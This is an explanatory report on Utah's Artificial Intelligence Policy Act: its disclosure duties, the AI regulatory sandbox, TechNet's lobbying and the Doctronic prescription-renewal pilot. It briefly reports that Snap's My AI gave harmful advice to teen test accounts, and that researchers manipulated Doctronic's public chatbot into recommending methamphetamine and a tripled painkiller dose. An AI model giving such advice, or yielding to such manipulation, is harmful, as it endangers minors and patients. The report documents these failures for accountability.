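# TechNet and Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act: the disclosure rule, the regulatory sandbox and the case for light-touch AI law

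## TechNet, the Utah law and how it was passed

Utah enacted the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024 as Senate Bill 149 (SB 149). The Act holds businesses responsible when their use of generative AI breaks consumer law, requires some to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, and creates a state office that can relax rules for companies testing AI products. It governs how businesses use AI and places almost no requirements on how AI models are built.

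TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, had no documented part in passing the Act. It has since presented Utah's program as an example to legislators in another state, and in 2026 it opposed a Utah bill that would have put safety duties on large AI developers. These actions have drawn the Act into a wider argument over whether a light-touch law can take the place of safety rules for the most capable models.

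### TechNet and its state lobbying

TechNet's *2026 State Policy Principles* describes the group as a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives". It counts more than 100 member businesses, from startups to the largest firms in the industry, which together employ over five million people. TechNet's *Our Story* calls it a "full-service trade association", while Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) calls it a tech lobbying group, which companies join for support in Washington and to fight off bills they dislike. Several AI developers belong. TechNet announced Anthropic and the payments company Block as new members together, and announced OpenAI and Scale AI separately. The model developer Cohere and the chipmaker TSMC joined in October 2024.

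TechNet does much of its work in state capitals. It says its 50-state program lobbies legislators and regulators, introduces member companies to policymakers, supplies policy expertise and gives local support to the group's federal campaigns. Regional directors run the program, and none of them works from Utah. In the spring of 2024, Dylan Hoffman covered the state from Sacramento. He also covered Arizona, California, Hawaii, Nevada and New Mexico, according to TechNet's staff profile *Dylan Hoffman*. His deputy, Jose Torres, covered the same six states when TechNet hired him. TechNet later assigned Utah and six other states in the Mountain West and the Plains to Andrew Wood, a former Colorado lobbyist in Denver. TechNet's *Andrew Wood* still listed Utah among his states in July 2026. When Wood joined, the state team was tracking nearly 3,300 bills across eight regions.

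### What the Act set out to do

The bill's sponsor, the Republican state senator Kirk Cullimore, wanted a modest law. "In Utah, we believe government should have a light touch," he told a House committee, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Utah Department of Commerce, which oversees many of the state's licensed occupations, told senators in its slides, *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), "We can't regulate what we don't understand." The department wanted to attract AI companies and to protect consumers from deception, fraud and threats to their data. It proposed to learn what further rules were needed by watching companies use AI.

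The Act has three main parts. Under one of them, as set out in the final text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a company that breaks a law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. The Act defines "generative AI" as a system that learns from data, communicates with a person by text, sound or image, and produces unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. The department's example was an AI consultancy that generates advertisements in real time. If an advertisement unlawfully uses a famous person's likeness, the consultancy cannot blame the software. Under a matching clause in the criminal code, a person who commits an offense with the help of generative AI, or deliberately prompts it to commit one, may be guilty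 of that offense.

How much this changed the law is debatable. Brandon Reilly, a lawyer at the firm Manatt, told IAPP that Utah had mainly clarified that existing laws apply to generative AI. That clarification is limited by Utah's list of deceptive sales practices, which the Act reprints and which covers a supplier who misleads a customer "knowingly or intentionally". A company whose chatbot invents a discount cannot blame the chatbot as a defense, but it might still argue that it did not know, and nothing in the Act expressly rules out that argument.

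The second part, the disclosure duty, requires licensed professionals to tell people at the outset that they are dealing with generative AI. Other businesses covered by consumer law must do so only when someone asks.

The third part is the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ("the Office"), in the Department of Commerce, which runs a research and testing program called the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. The Office chooses areas of AI to study, invites companies to take part, and reports its findings and any laws it recommends to a legislative committee every year. It can also sign a contract with a company, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, that temporarily relaxes particular rules or penalties for that company.

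The chapter containing the Office and the Learning Laboratory was due to expire on 1 May 2025, exactly a year after it took effect, while the ban on blaming the AI and the disclosure duty had no end date. A first mitigation agreement could last twelve months, so almost any full-length agreement would have run past the chapter's expiry unless the legislature acted. It did, and the Office was still supervising company tests in September 2026, when *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described its work in the *Salt Lake Tribune*.

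### Sandboxes and frontier safety bills

A regulatory sandbox is a program that lets a company test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and official supervision. The company is protected from rules that may not fit its product, and the regulator can see how the product behaves before writing permanent rules. The Act uses the terms "learning laboratory" and "regulatory mitigation", but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* page now describes a "supervised AI Sandbox program" for testing new products "under agreed conditions and close oversight".

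Utah had already opened several sandboxes, including one for financial technology in 2019 and one for any industry in 2021. Jacey Skinner, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, told IAPP that companies were slow to join the financial sandbox but that it later played a major role in shaping the state's rules. That history helps explain why an AI version met so little resistance. Texas has since passed a law to create an AI sandbox under its Department of Information Resources, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*.

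A frontier safety bill instead puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. For example, it may require them to publish plans for managing severe risks and report serious incidents to the state. Utah's example is HB 286, a 2026 bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, also a Republican. The law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) summarized it as strict transparency and child safety requirements for large AI developers. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

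A sandbox is voluntary and reduces a company's obligations for one product, while a frontier safety bill imposes new obligations on every developer above some threshold. SB 149 contains no obligations of the kind found in a frontier safety bill. Its mandatory rules apply to people and businesses that use generative AI, and it does not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or publish safety plans.

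### From introduction to signature

The text of SB 149 became public on 25 January 2024, and the Senate introduced it the next day. Cullimore was chief sponsor, and Representative Jefferson Moss carried the bill in the House. Margaret Busse, executive director of the Department of Commerce, helped Cullimore present it to committees in both chambers. Greg Whisenant, a policy adviser in the department, joined them in the Senate. The bill history in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) shows that nobody voted against it at any stage.

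| Date in 2024 | Stage | Yes | No | Absent or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Senate Business and Labor Committee | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 February | Senate, second reading | 22 | 0 | 7 |
| 13 February | Senate, third reading | 26 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 February | House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 28 February | House, third reading | 73 | 0 | 2 |

The only amendment in the bill's legislative history corrected a cross-reference in the definition of a regulatory mitigation agreement. Cullimore, who sat on the Senate committee, moved it on 8 February. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee for six days because of its fiscal impact, although the bill appropriated no money, and then passed it unchanged. The governor signed it on 13 March, and it took effect on 1 May.

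The legislature considered SB 149 quickly, even for an uncontested bill. According to timestamps in the bill history, the two chambers spent less than twenty minutes on it in floor debate, including roll calls. The Senate committee dealt with nine bills in 92 minutes on the morning it heard SB 149. The House committee's 67-minute meeting also covered fireworks sales, historic preservation and two ceremonial resolutions. The public record of the arguments for and against the Act is therefore thin, and most of it comes from the people who proposed the bill.

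The department's slides included two bans that are not in the final text of SB 149, one on distributing counterfeit intimate images and one on using AI to sexually exploit a minor. As examples of the relief a company might get in the sandbox, the department listed caps on penalties and limited exemptions from law. A second copy of the slides, kept by the Utah Legislature, confirms that the department showed nearly the same ones to the House committee.

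### Who spoke at the hearings

Six members of the public spoke in the Senate on 8 February. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes, Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) put five of them in favor:

- Ginger Chinn, vice president of the Salt Lake Chamber, a business association
- David Barney, chief executive of the startup ElizaChat
- Barclay Burns, chief executive of Generative Impact
- Bo Nemelka, a strategy partner at the health system Intermountain Health
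- Ryan Allenbach, chief executive of Agreed Software

The sixth, Bree Jones of Gamezer Studio, "spoke to the bill", the clerk's phrase for a speaker recorded neither for nor against. Nobody spoke in opposition. The clerk noted opponents of three other bills that morning, on fair housing, insurance cost sharing and drinking water, so the minutes would very probably have included any opponent of SB 149 too.

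Seven people spoke at the House hearing on 20 February. According to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes, House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024), six supported the bill: Barney and Burns again, Nate Sanders of the company Artifact, a Brigham Young University professor listed as Zack Boyd, and two people with no stated affiliation, John Wright and Gabby Wright. Joe Ross, from a nonprofit AI developer, also spoke, but the minutes record no position for him.

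At least two of these supporters seem to have later worked with the Office. ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot, received a regulatory mitigation agreement under the Act. StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* reported that the Office's director when it opened in July 2024 was Zach Boyd, apparently the same professor. Neither case is improper, since people who expect to use or run a program are the most likely to speak for it. But no consumer group appears in either set of minutes, so the hearings gave legislators little help in judging the program's risks.

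The state has been open about industry's involvement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* credits the Act to "close collaboration with leaders from industry, academia, and government". At the launch of the Office, a speaker from a company applying AI to mental health welcomed the arrangement, saying that the more such companies showed the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy" (TechBuzz News, 2024).

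### TechNet's part in 2024

TechNet does not appear in either set of minutes, and no TechNet letter, statement or testimony on SB 149 from 2024 has surfaced. The group could still have been involved, because minutes record people who speak at a hearing, not a phone call to the sponsor or a meeting with the department. TechNet may have favored the bill and seen no need to say so, had doubts too small to raise in public, or spent the session on other states. Hoffman was also responsible for California.

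The closest thing to a TechNet view from the time is its *2024 State Policy Principles* (2023), dated the month before the bill appeared. In the chapter on AI, TechNet asked states to rely on existing law where it already protects people, and to leave enforcement to state agencies rather than private lawsuits. It also wanted rules to encourage clear disclosure, with chatbots "clearly identified". SB 149 fits those requests fairly well. It extends existing consumer law, puts the Division of Consumer Protection in charge of the AI rules and includes a disclosure requirement.

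The Act fits TechNet's other requests less well. TechNet wanted companies to have a right to fix a violation after notice, but the Act provides a period to fix problems only within a mitigation agreement. TechNet also wanted damages limited to proven harm, while the Act allows a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation of its AI consumer rules without any showing of harm. The principles would therefore have given TechNet reasons both to welcome the bill and to ask for changes. It is unclear from them which it would have done, and the AI chapter mentions neither Utah nor sandboxes.

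The AI chapter of the 2026 edition also omits sandboxes, even though TechNet had by then begun using Utah's as an example, presenting it to New Mexico legislators in October 2025.

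## What businesses must disclose, and how the duty was narrowed

The Act requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when someone asks, and licensed professionals to disclose it up front. The legislature narrowed both duties in 2025.

### The 2024 rule

A system counts as generative AI under the Utah Legislature's definition only if it meets every requirement, including producing unscripted output. The definition therefore excludes phone menus that play recorded options and website assistants that pick from a fixed list of replies.

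The on-request duty applied to anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person in dealings covered by a law that the Division of Consumer Protection enforces. If asked, the business had to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that the person was dealing with AI and not a human. The law firm Alston & Bird read this duty as covering dealings between businesses and dealings with employees, as well as sales to consumers.

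The up-front duty applied to "regulated occupations", which are those that the Department of Commerce regulates and that require a state license or certification. Anyone providing such a service had to disclose the use of AI prominently, even if the customer did not ask. The disclosure had to be made aloud at the start of a spoken conversation and by electronic message before a written one. Disclosure did not replace a license, so a company could not practice medicine through a chatbot merely by telling patients that they were dealing with AI.

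The same section of the Act also barred businesses from blaming the AI for a violation. The bar covers unlawful statements and acts by the AI itself, as well as AI "used in furtherance of the violation", such as software that helps a human salesperson prepare a false claim.

The Division enforces these rules and can either impose the fine of up to $2,500 per violation itself or go to court. A court can order the company to stop, impose the same fine, and make it give up money it earned by breaking the rule, which can then go to the people it injured. Defying an order can cost up to $5,000 per violation. The Act does not specify whether an undisclosed chatbot counts as one violation or as one for every customer it misled, so the maximum fine for a busy chatbot could be $2,500 or many times that.

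### The 2025 amendment

A year later, Cullimore narrowed his own law with SB 226. He said the first version was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for small businesses that handle no sensitive information, such as salons and barber shops (Sollitt, *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses*). Those businesses could face more than the duty to answer a question truthfully. Barbers and hairdressers need a state license in Utah, so the up-front duty could apply to them as it did to doctors.

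SB 226, enacted as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), replaced the disclosure section from 7 May 2025 and postponed the expiry of the chapter that governs the Office. The rule is now in a separate chapter of the state code, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Amendments to that chapter in 2026 changed only cross-references.

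The on-request duty now covers only consumer transactions, a term that excludes the sale of securities and insurance, according to Alston & Bird. The customer must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or AI. The bill's first draft, published by the Utah Legislature, required a clear and conspicuous answer, but the enacted text requires only that the business disclose.

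The definition of generative AI is narrower too, and now covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". A tool that only transcribes a lawyer's meeting with a client probably falls outside it, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *AI Compliance Chart for Businesses* (2025).

Licensed professionals now have to disclose up front only in a "high-risk artificial intelligence interaction". An interaction is high-risk if it involves any of the following:

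- the collection of sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data
- personalized recommendations, advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, such as medical, mental health, legal or financial advice
- any other application that the Division adds by rule

Under the statute, an interaction is high-risk if it collects sensitive data *or* involves significant decisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* and Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) both wrongly say it must do both, which makes the duty seem narrower than it is.

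Cullimore proposed a floor amendment, dated 25 February 2025 and published by the Utah Legislature, that would have narrowed the duty further by counting only advice "intended to be relied upon". The test would have become what the company intended rather than how a reasonable customer would treat the advice, so a company could have pointed to a disclaimer to show that it did not intend customers to rely on its advice. The enacted law does not contain that wording.

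SB 226 also created a safe harbor. The Division cannot bring an enforcement action over a missing disclosure if the AI itself clearly and conspicuously discloses that it is generative AI, is not human, or is an AI assistant. It must do so both at the outset and throughout the interaction. (Both summaries say "at the outset or throughout", which makes compliance sound easier than it is.) The safe harbor covers only the disclosure duties, so a chatbot's owner can still face a claim under consumer law if the chatbot gives false information about a warranty.

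One change favors the state, because a breach of the disclosure rule now also counts as a deceptive practice under Utah's general consumer law. SB 226 invokes a clause that lacks the words "knowingly or intentionally", though those words do limit the list of specific deceptive practices that follows it. On its face, the clause therefore does not require the Division to prove that a company meant to hide its chatbot.

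### Three chatbots under both versions

Suppose a shop uses a generative AI chatbot to answer questions about stock and returns, and a medical clinic uses two more, one to book appointments and one to check symptoms.

| System | 2024 rule | Rule since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot | The shop discloses if a customer asks | The shop discloses if a customer asks clearly |
| Clinic's scheduling bot | The clinic probably discloses before the conversation starts | The clinician probably discloses before the conversation starts if the bot collects health data; otherwise the clinic discloses if a patient asks clearly |
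| Clinic's symptom checker | The clinic discloses before the conversation starts | The clinician discloses before the conversation starts |

The narrower rule changes little for the shop, which must still answer truthfully when asked "Are you a real person?" A remark such as "You type fast" might have counted as a prompt in 2024, but it is not a clear request, which the law now requires.

The scheduling bot is the hard case because both versions apply the up-front duty to AI used "in the provision of regulated services" without settling whether booking an appointment is part of providing medical care. Cullimore's concern for salons suggests that he thought the 2024 rule covered such tools. Under the 2025 rule, a bot that takes only a name and a preferred time is not high-risk. If it also asks for the reason for the visit, it collects health data, which is enough to make the interaction high-risk.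 A cautious clinic would use the safe harbor and keep an AI label on the screen throughout.

The amendment changes almost nothing for the symptom checker, which both collects health data and gives medical advice. Knobbe Martens describes a video appointment in which an AI program listens and shows the patient written recommendations. If the doctor confirms that the recommendations come from AI only when the patient asks halfway through, the disclosure is too late. Telling the patient aloud at the start is not enough, because the recommendations are in writing. But if the program labels itself from start to finish, the doctor is safe without personally disclosing anything.

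The outcome could be different if a software company sold the same symptom checker directly to the public. The 2025 duty to disclose up front applies to "an individual providing services in a regulated occupation", while the 2024 text used "a person", which in law usually includes companies. Knobbe Martens conclude that a wearable device that answers health questions probably needs no disclosure, because no licensed individual is providing the service. They think a bank's AI web portal probably does need one, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. So a patient may get an automatic warning from a clinic's bot but not from a device giving the same advice. A separate 2025 law, HB 452, closes this gap only for mental health chatbots.

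### TechNet's principles on disclosure

TechNet's 2025 state principles called for clear disclosure "where a reasonable person might otherwise believe they are interacting with another person". For ordinary businesses, this went further than Utah law ever did. A shop's chatbot with a human name and a friendly manner would call for disclosure under TechNet's test, while SB 149 required the shop to disclose only if someone asked. But TechNet wanted regulation to "encourage" disclosure, which need not mean requiring it.

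The 2026 edition is more guarded. TechNet now wants chatbot disclosure laws to be "risk-based", meaning that high-risk uses "may warrant user notification" while low-risk uses should not carry the same requirements. The new text keeps the reasonable person standard, but only as a guide to what any disclosure should cover. TechNet also wants each duty assigned to the right company in the chain from developer to user.

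SB 226 fits TechNet's 2026 text well. It keeps the up-front duty for high-risk conversations and places its duties on the business or professional using the AI, not on the developer of the underlying model. But there is no evidence that TechNet influenced the bill. Cullimore introduced it in February 2025, when TechNet's principles still contained the older test, and the risk-based wording came a year later. TechNet could have argued privately for a narrower rule before it changed its published text. It could equally have learned from Utah, or both could have followed a wider trend. The Future of Privacy Forum saw Utah's 2025 laws as part of a national move toward concentrating AI rules on high-risk sectors.

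No TechNet statement, letter or testimony on SB 226 has surfaced. Committee reports from the Utah State Senate (2025) and the Utah House of Representatives (2025) record votes of 5–0 and 7–0, with three members absent each time, but don't list witnesses. TechNet took a public position on another Utah AI bill a year later, when Andrew Wood criticized HB 286 in the Daily Herald's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*.

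### Does disclosure make AI safer?

Telling people that they are talking to AI does not improve what the AI tells them. In 2023 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave users of all ages a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology. Utah later sued Snap. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), My AI told a test account registered to a 15-year-old how to cover up the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and gave a supposed 13-year-old tips on setting the mood for sex with a 31-year-old.

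Users did not need to ask whether My AI was human, because its name told them. Snap also showed a disclaimer before first use, although the Division found that users could bypass it by leaving the app and coming back. The alleged failure was in testing, and Snap's senior engineering managers called the launch "reckless" for that reason, according to internal messages in the complaint, as reported by News From The States. In testimony on a Maryland chatbot bill, the advocacy group EPIC (2026) urged legislatures to address such failures directly with laws that force companies to design safer chatbots.

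Defenders of a light-touch law can point to the same lawsuit, because Utah did not need an AI safety statute to bring it. The state sued Snap in June 2025 under its general consumer law and its privacy law, and none of the three counts relies on the AI disclosure rule. Utah argues that releasing My AI without adequate testing, despite known risks, was an unconscionable business practice, and that Snap deceived users by presenting the chatbot as safe. It also accuses Snap of sharing users' conversations with OpenAI without proper notice. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) called the case the first of its kind under the privacy law. If the state wins on the testing claim, Utah's existing law will impose something close to a duty to test consumer chatbots before release.

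That would be a substantial answer to the objection, but only if the state wins. Snap (2025) argued in its own complaint that the features Utah objects to fall within Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over content posted by others, and that constitutional protections apply whichever consumer or privacy law the state uses. The Section 230 argument looks weaker for My AI than for the rest of Snapchat, because no other user wrote the chatbot's replies.

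Lawsuits are also slow. Utah sued about two years after My AI appeared, and a court order can protect only later users. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking court-ordered safeguards as well as money, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Those safeguards, too, could protect only later users.

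TechNet wants states to use the powers they already have and to add AI-specific ones only where those are "demonstrably inadequate". But it also asks them not to hold developers or businesses liable for "unknown, unintended, or unforeseen circumstances" arising from their AI. Many chatbot failures are unforeseen, so this limit would restrict the liability that is supposed to make new safety rules unnecessary. Utah's claim against Snap might survive the limit, because the state alleges that the company knew the risks.

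## How the sandbox works and what it has produced

The Learning Laboratory is meant to catch problems earlier than lawsuits such as Utah's case against Snap. The Office has signed at least seven agreements with companies, all in health care. The best-documented agreement covers an AI system that renews prescriptions. Early results show how often doctors agreed with the software, but do not yet show whether patients benefited.

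### How a company gets an agreement

Anyone can apply who has or wants customers in Utah, uses AI, and would benefit from regulatory relief, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The current statute, the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), requires an applicant to show:

- the expertise to develop, use or supervise the technology responsibly
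- enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the identified risks
- an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks
- a test whose scale, scope and length suit the risks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says that the likely benefits must outweigh the risks. The statutory condition is easier to meet because it requires only that the benefits may outweigh the risks.

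For health products, the process has eight steps. It starts with an informal conversation, a proposal of two to ten pages and a meeting to discuss it. The company then writes a longer proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, which the Office reviews before passing it to outside clinical, technical and public health experts. After another meeting, the company hands over its privacy policy, insurance policy and a demonstration version that the Office can try to break. The two sides then negotiate terms and sign. The head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

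During the test, the company sends the Office data every month and meets officials to discuss it. Every quarter it should also publish figures, including how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with one another. Two doctors can reach different decisions about the same patient, so some disagreement with the software is normal. An annual report, due by the end of the eleventh month, covers safety, benefits and lessons learned, and can include a request for an extension or a change in the law.

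### What the state can relax, and for how long

An agreement can exempt a company from a particular rule, cap its fines, or give it time, such as 30 days, to fix a breach before any penalty. It can also protect the company from state enforcement while it keeps to the negotiated terms. Every other law still applies. The Office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. A company that breaks the law or the agreement risks immediate removal and the usual civil and criminal penalties.

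The first test period lasts at most twelve months. The Office can grant two extensions of twelve months each, so the relief can last up to three years, after which the ordinary rules apply again. A permanent exemption would require changing the law or the agency's own rules.

A mitigation agreement also differs from a safe harbor such as the one SB 226 created for chatbots that label themselves as AI. Any company that meets the published conditions can use that safe harbor without asking the state. A mitigation agreement covers one company and one product, and the company has to negotiate it. Its terms can include a safe harbor for that company alone.

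The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praises the Act for "leading the way", warned in *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) that negotiating with one company at a time risks preferential treatment and will be hard to scale up because each waiver takes so much paperwork. It wants sandboxes to move toward waivers based on performance benchmarks as data come in, which would make sandboxes work more like safe harbors.

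### HB 320 and the repeal date

The legislature revised the program in 2026 through HB 320, sponsored by Representative Paul Cutler, with Cullimore as Senate sponsor. The bill, enacted as the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), took effect on 6 May that year and added joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how an existing state law or rule applies to an AI technology. A clinic unsure whether its booking bot must identify itself at the outset could request a written answer without seeking an exemption. HB 320 also allowed courts, public schools and universities, and local governments to sign agreements alongside the Office.

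HB 320 also gave companies and the Office more freedom in other ways. It raised the number of possible extensions from one to two. It made limits on the number of users and on location optional, though the Office still tells the public that every agreement must spell them out. It also removed terms on "when restitution to users may be required" from the definition of regulatory mitigation. The statute no longer mentions restitution, but an agreement can probably still require it under a general clause on other terms.

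HB 320 weakened the program's link to learning by repealing two requirements in the 2024 law. The Office had to consider a product's relevance to its research agenda when choosing participants, and it had to work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes. The Office still uses benchmarks, though the law no longer requires it to. But every agreement must now specify what the company will disclose to consumers and what it will report for audits, and the Office's annual report to legislators must cover the agreements it has signed.

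The Utah Legislature had already postponed the program's expiry through SB 332, *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), whose only purpose was to move the chapter's repeal from 1 May 2025 to 1 July 2027. The bill's default effective date was 7 May 2025, six days after the chapter was due to expire, so a clause let it take effect sooner if two-thirds of each chamber approved. Unless legislators extend the chapter again, a twelve-month agreement signed in October 2026 would outlast it by about three months.

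### Who has signed

The Office's first agreement was with ElizaChat, according to The Enterprise, a Utah business newspaper. GovTech reported a second, with Dentacor, and the Office's FAQ lists five more companies.

| Company | What its AI does | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Supports teenagers' mental wellness through an app that schools can offer | December 2024 |
| Dentacor | Assists with dental care | May 2025 |
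| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for common conditions | January 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric prescriptions | 2026 |
| August AI | Renews prescriptions | October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and prescribes treatments for the skin | October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and plans pelvic floor therapy | October 2026 |

ElizaChat's agreement lets it introduce its app in stages in participating school districts. The app holds guided conversations, looks for signs of distress and alerts a trusted adult if the risk is high. It requires parental consent and does not provide therapy. The state wants to learn how well the app spots risks and how reliably it reports them to professionals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page. The page gives no results on either.

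Seven companies in about two years is a small sample, and they chose to take part. A company that expects its product to fail under supervision has little reason to volunteer. Intermountain Health, which like ElizaChat was a supporter at the 2024 hearings, has joined the clinical pilots along with University of Utah Health, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

The Office says the sandbox is open to every regulated field, and that health care dominates because its rules are so extensive and so far behind the technology. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the program misses AI that already complies with state rules. A landlord or employer using such AI doesn't need an agreement, so the Office gets no reports from them, even if the AI works badly.

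### The prescription-renewal pilot

Doctronic's agreement began in October 2025, its system went live in December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. A licensed prescriber usually has to approve a prescription renewal. The state agreed not to enforce its professional licensing rules against Doctronic for a year, so that the company's AI could decide on renewals of 192 drugs that the Foundation for American Innovation describes as low-risk. The AI cannot issue new prescriptions, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

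The agreement relaxes only Utah's rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. Later the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and Dinsmore expects reviewers to check a random sample of about 10%. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so routine renewals for one type of drug could have qualified it to advance for all the others. The Office now requires 250 within each medication group and must approve each advance. It has also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

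*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase on 4 November 2026. The original term ended in October, so the Office has presumably extended it, though no announcement has surfaced.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, TechTarget reported. Doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about six of every 100 cases. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, but the Office has begun an independent review.

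Other agreements set a higher standard. Legion's AI must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time over its first 250 requests, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the two companies measure agreement with doctors the same way, Legion could not have left its first stage with Doctronic's early figure.

After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate at most. These results are mildly reassuring about the software but provide little evidence about autonomous prescribing, since a practitioner had approved every renewal. The Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of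 benefits, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

#### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board asked the Office to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without contact with a physician, patients could "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". That kind of harm would be slow to appear in monthly incident reports. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, considers renewals a relatively low-risk use of AI, but he told Tanner that a patient's lab results might call for changing or stopping a drug.

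Security was another concern. About a month earlier, researchers had tricked Doctronic's technology into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories, tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They used the company's public chatbot. The Utah system has some separate safeguards, which the Office concluded substantially limit the risk to typical users.

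The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board's letter the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). News From The States reported that officials' main reason was that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Officials added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

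Patients bear much of the risk if these safeguards fail, and under the statute the state is not responsible for any damage. The Office replies that patients keep their full right to sue. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must have malpractice cover for AI or insure itself. The agreement signed by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also requires Doctronic to tell users at the start that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and that they can complain to the Office. These terms help an injured patient get compensation, but they do not address the board's point about treatment that slowly becomes out of date.

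### The October 2026 pilots and outside evaluators

Utah announced new health pilots and outside evaluators on 5 October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three pilots: acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), all three could eventually provide care without human review.

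Nolla's acne service goes further than Doctronic because its AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one a doctor chose. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The safeguards are correspondingly tighter. The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. At first, two independent doctors approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly checks of prescriptions already issued once doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time, with no missed safety stops, across hundreds of cases. Eventually, reviewers would check at least 10% of cases each month.

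Outside evaluators will vet new proposals for clinical and technical problems. Auditing firms and academic health organizations will also examine anonymized records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. This outside review partly addresses a problem with the Office's design. The Office's mission includes both protecting the public and fostering innovation, so it supervises the same AI products it promotes.

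In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* stated that the AI "allows patients to safely renew and manage prescriptions in minutes". But about three months later, the Office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about the system's performance.

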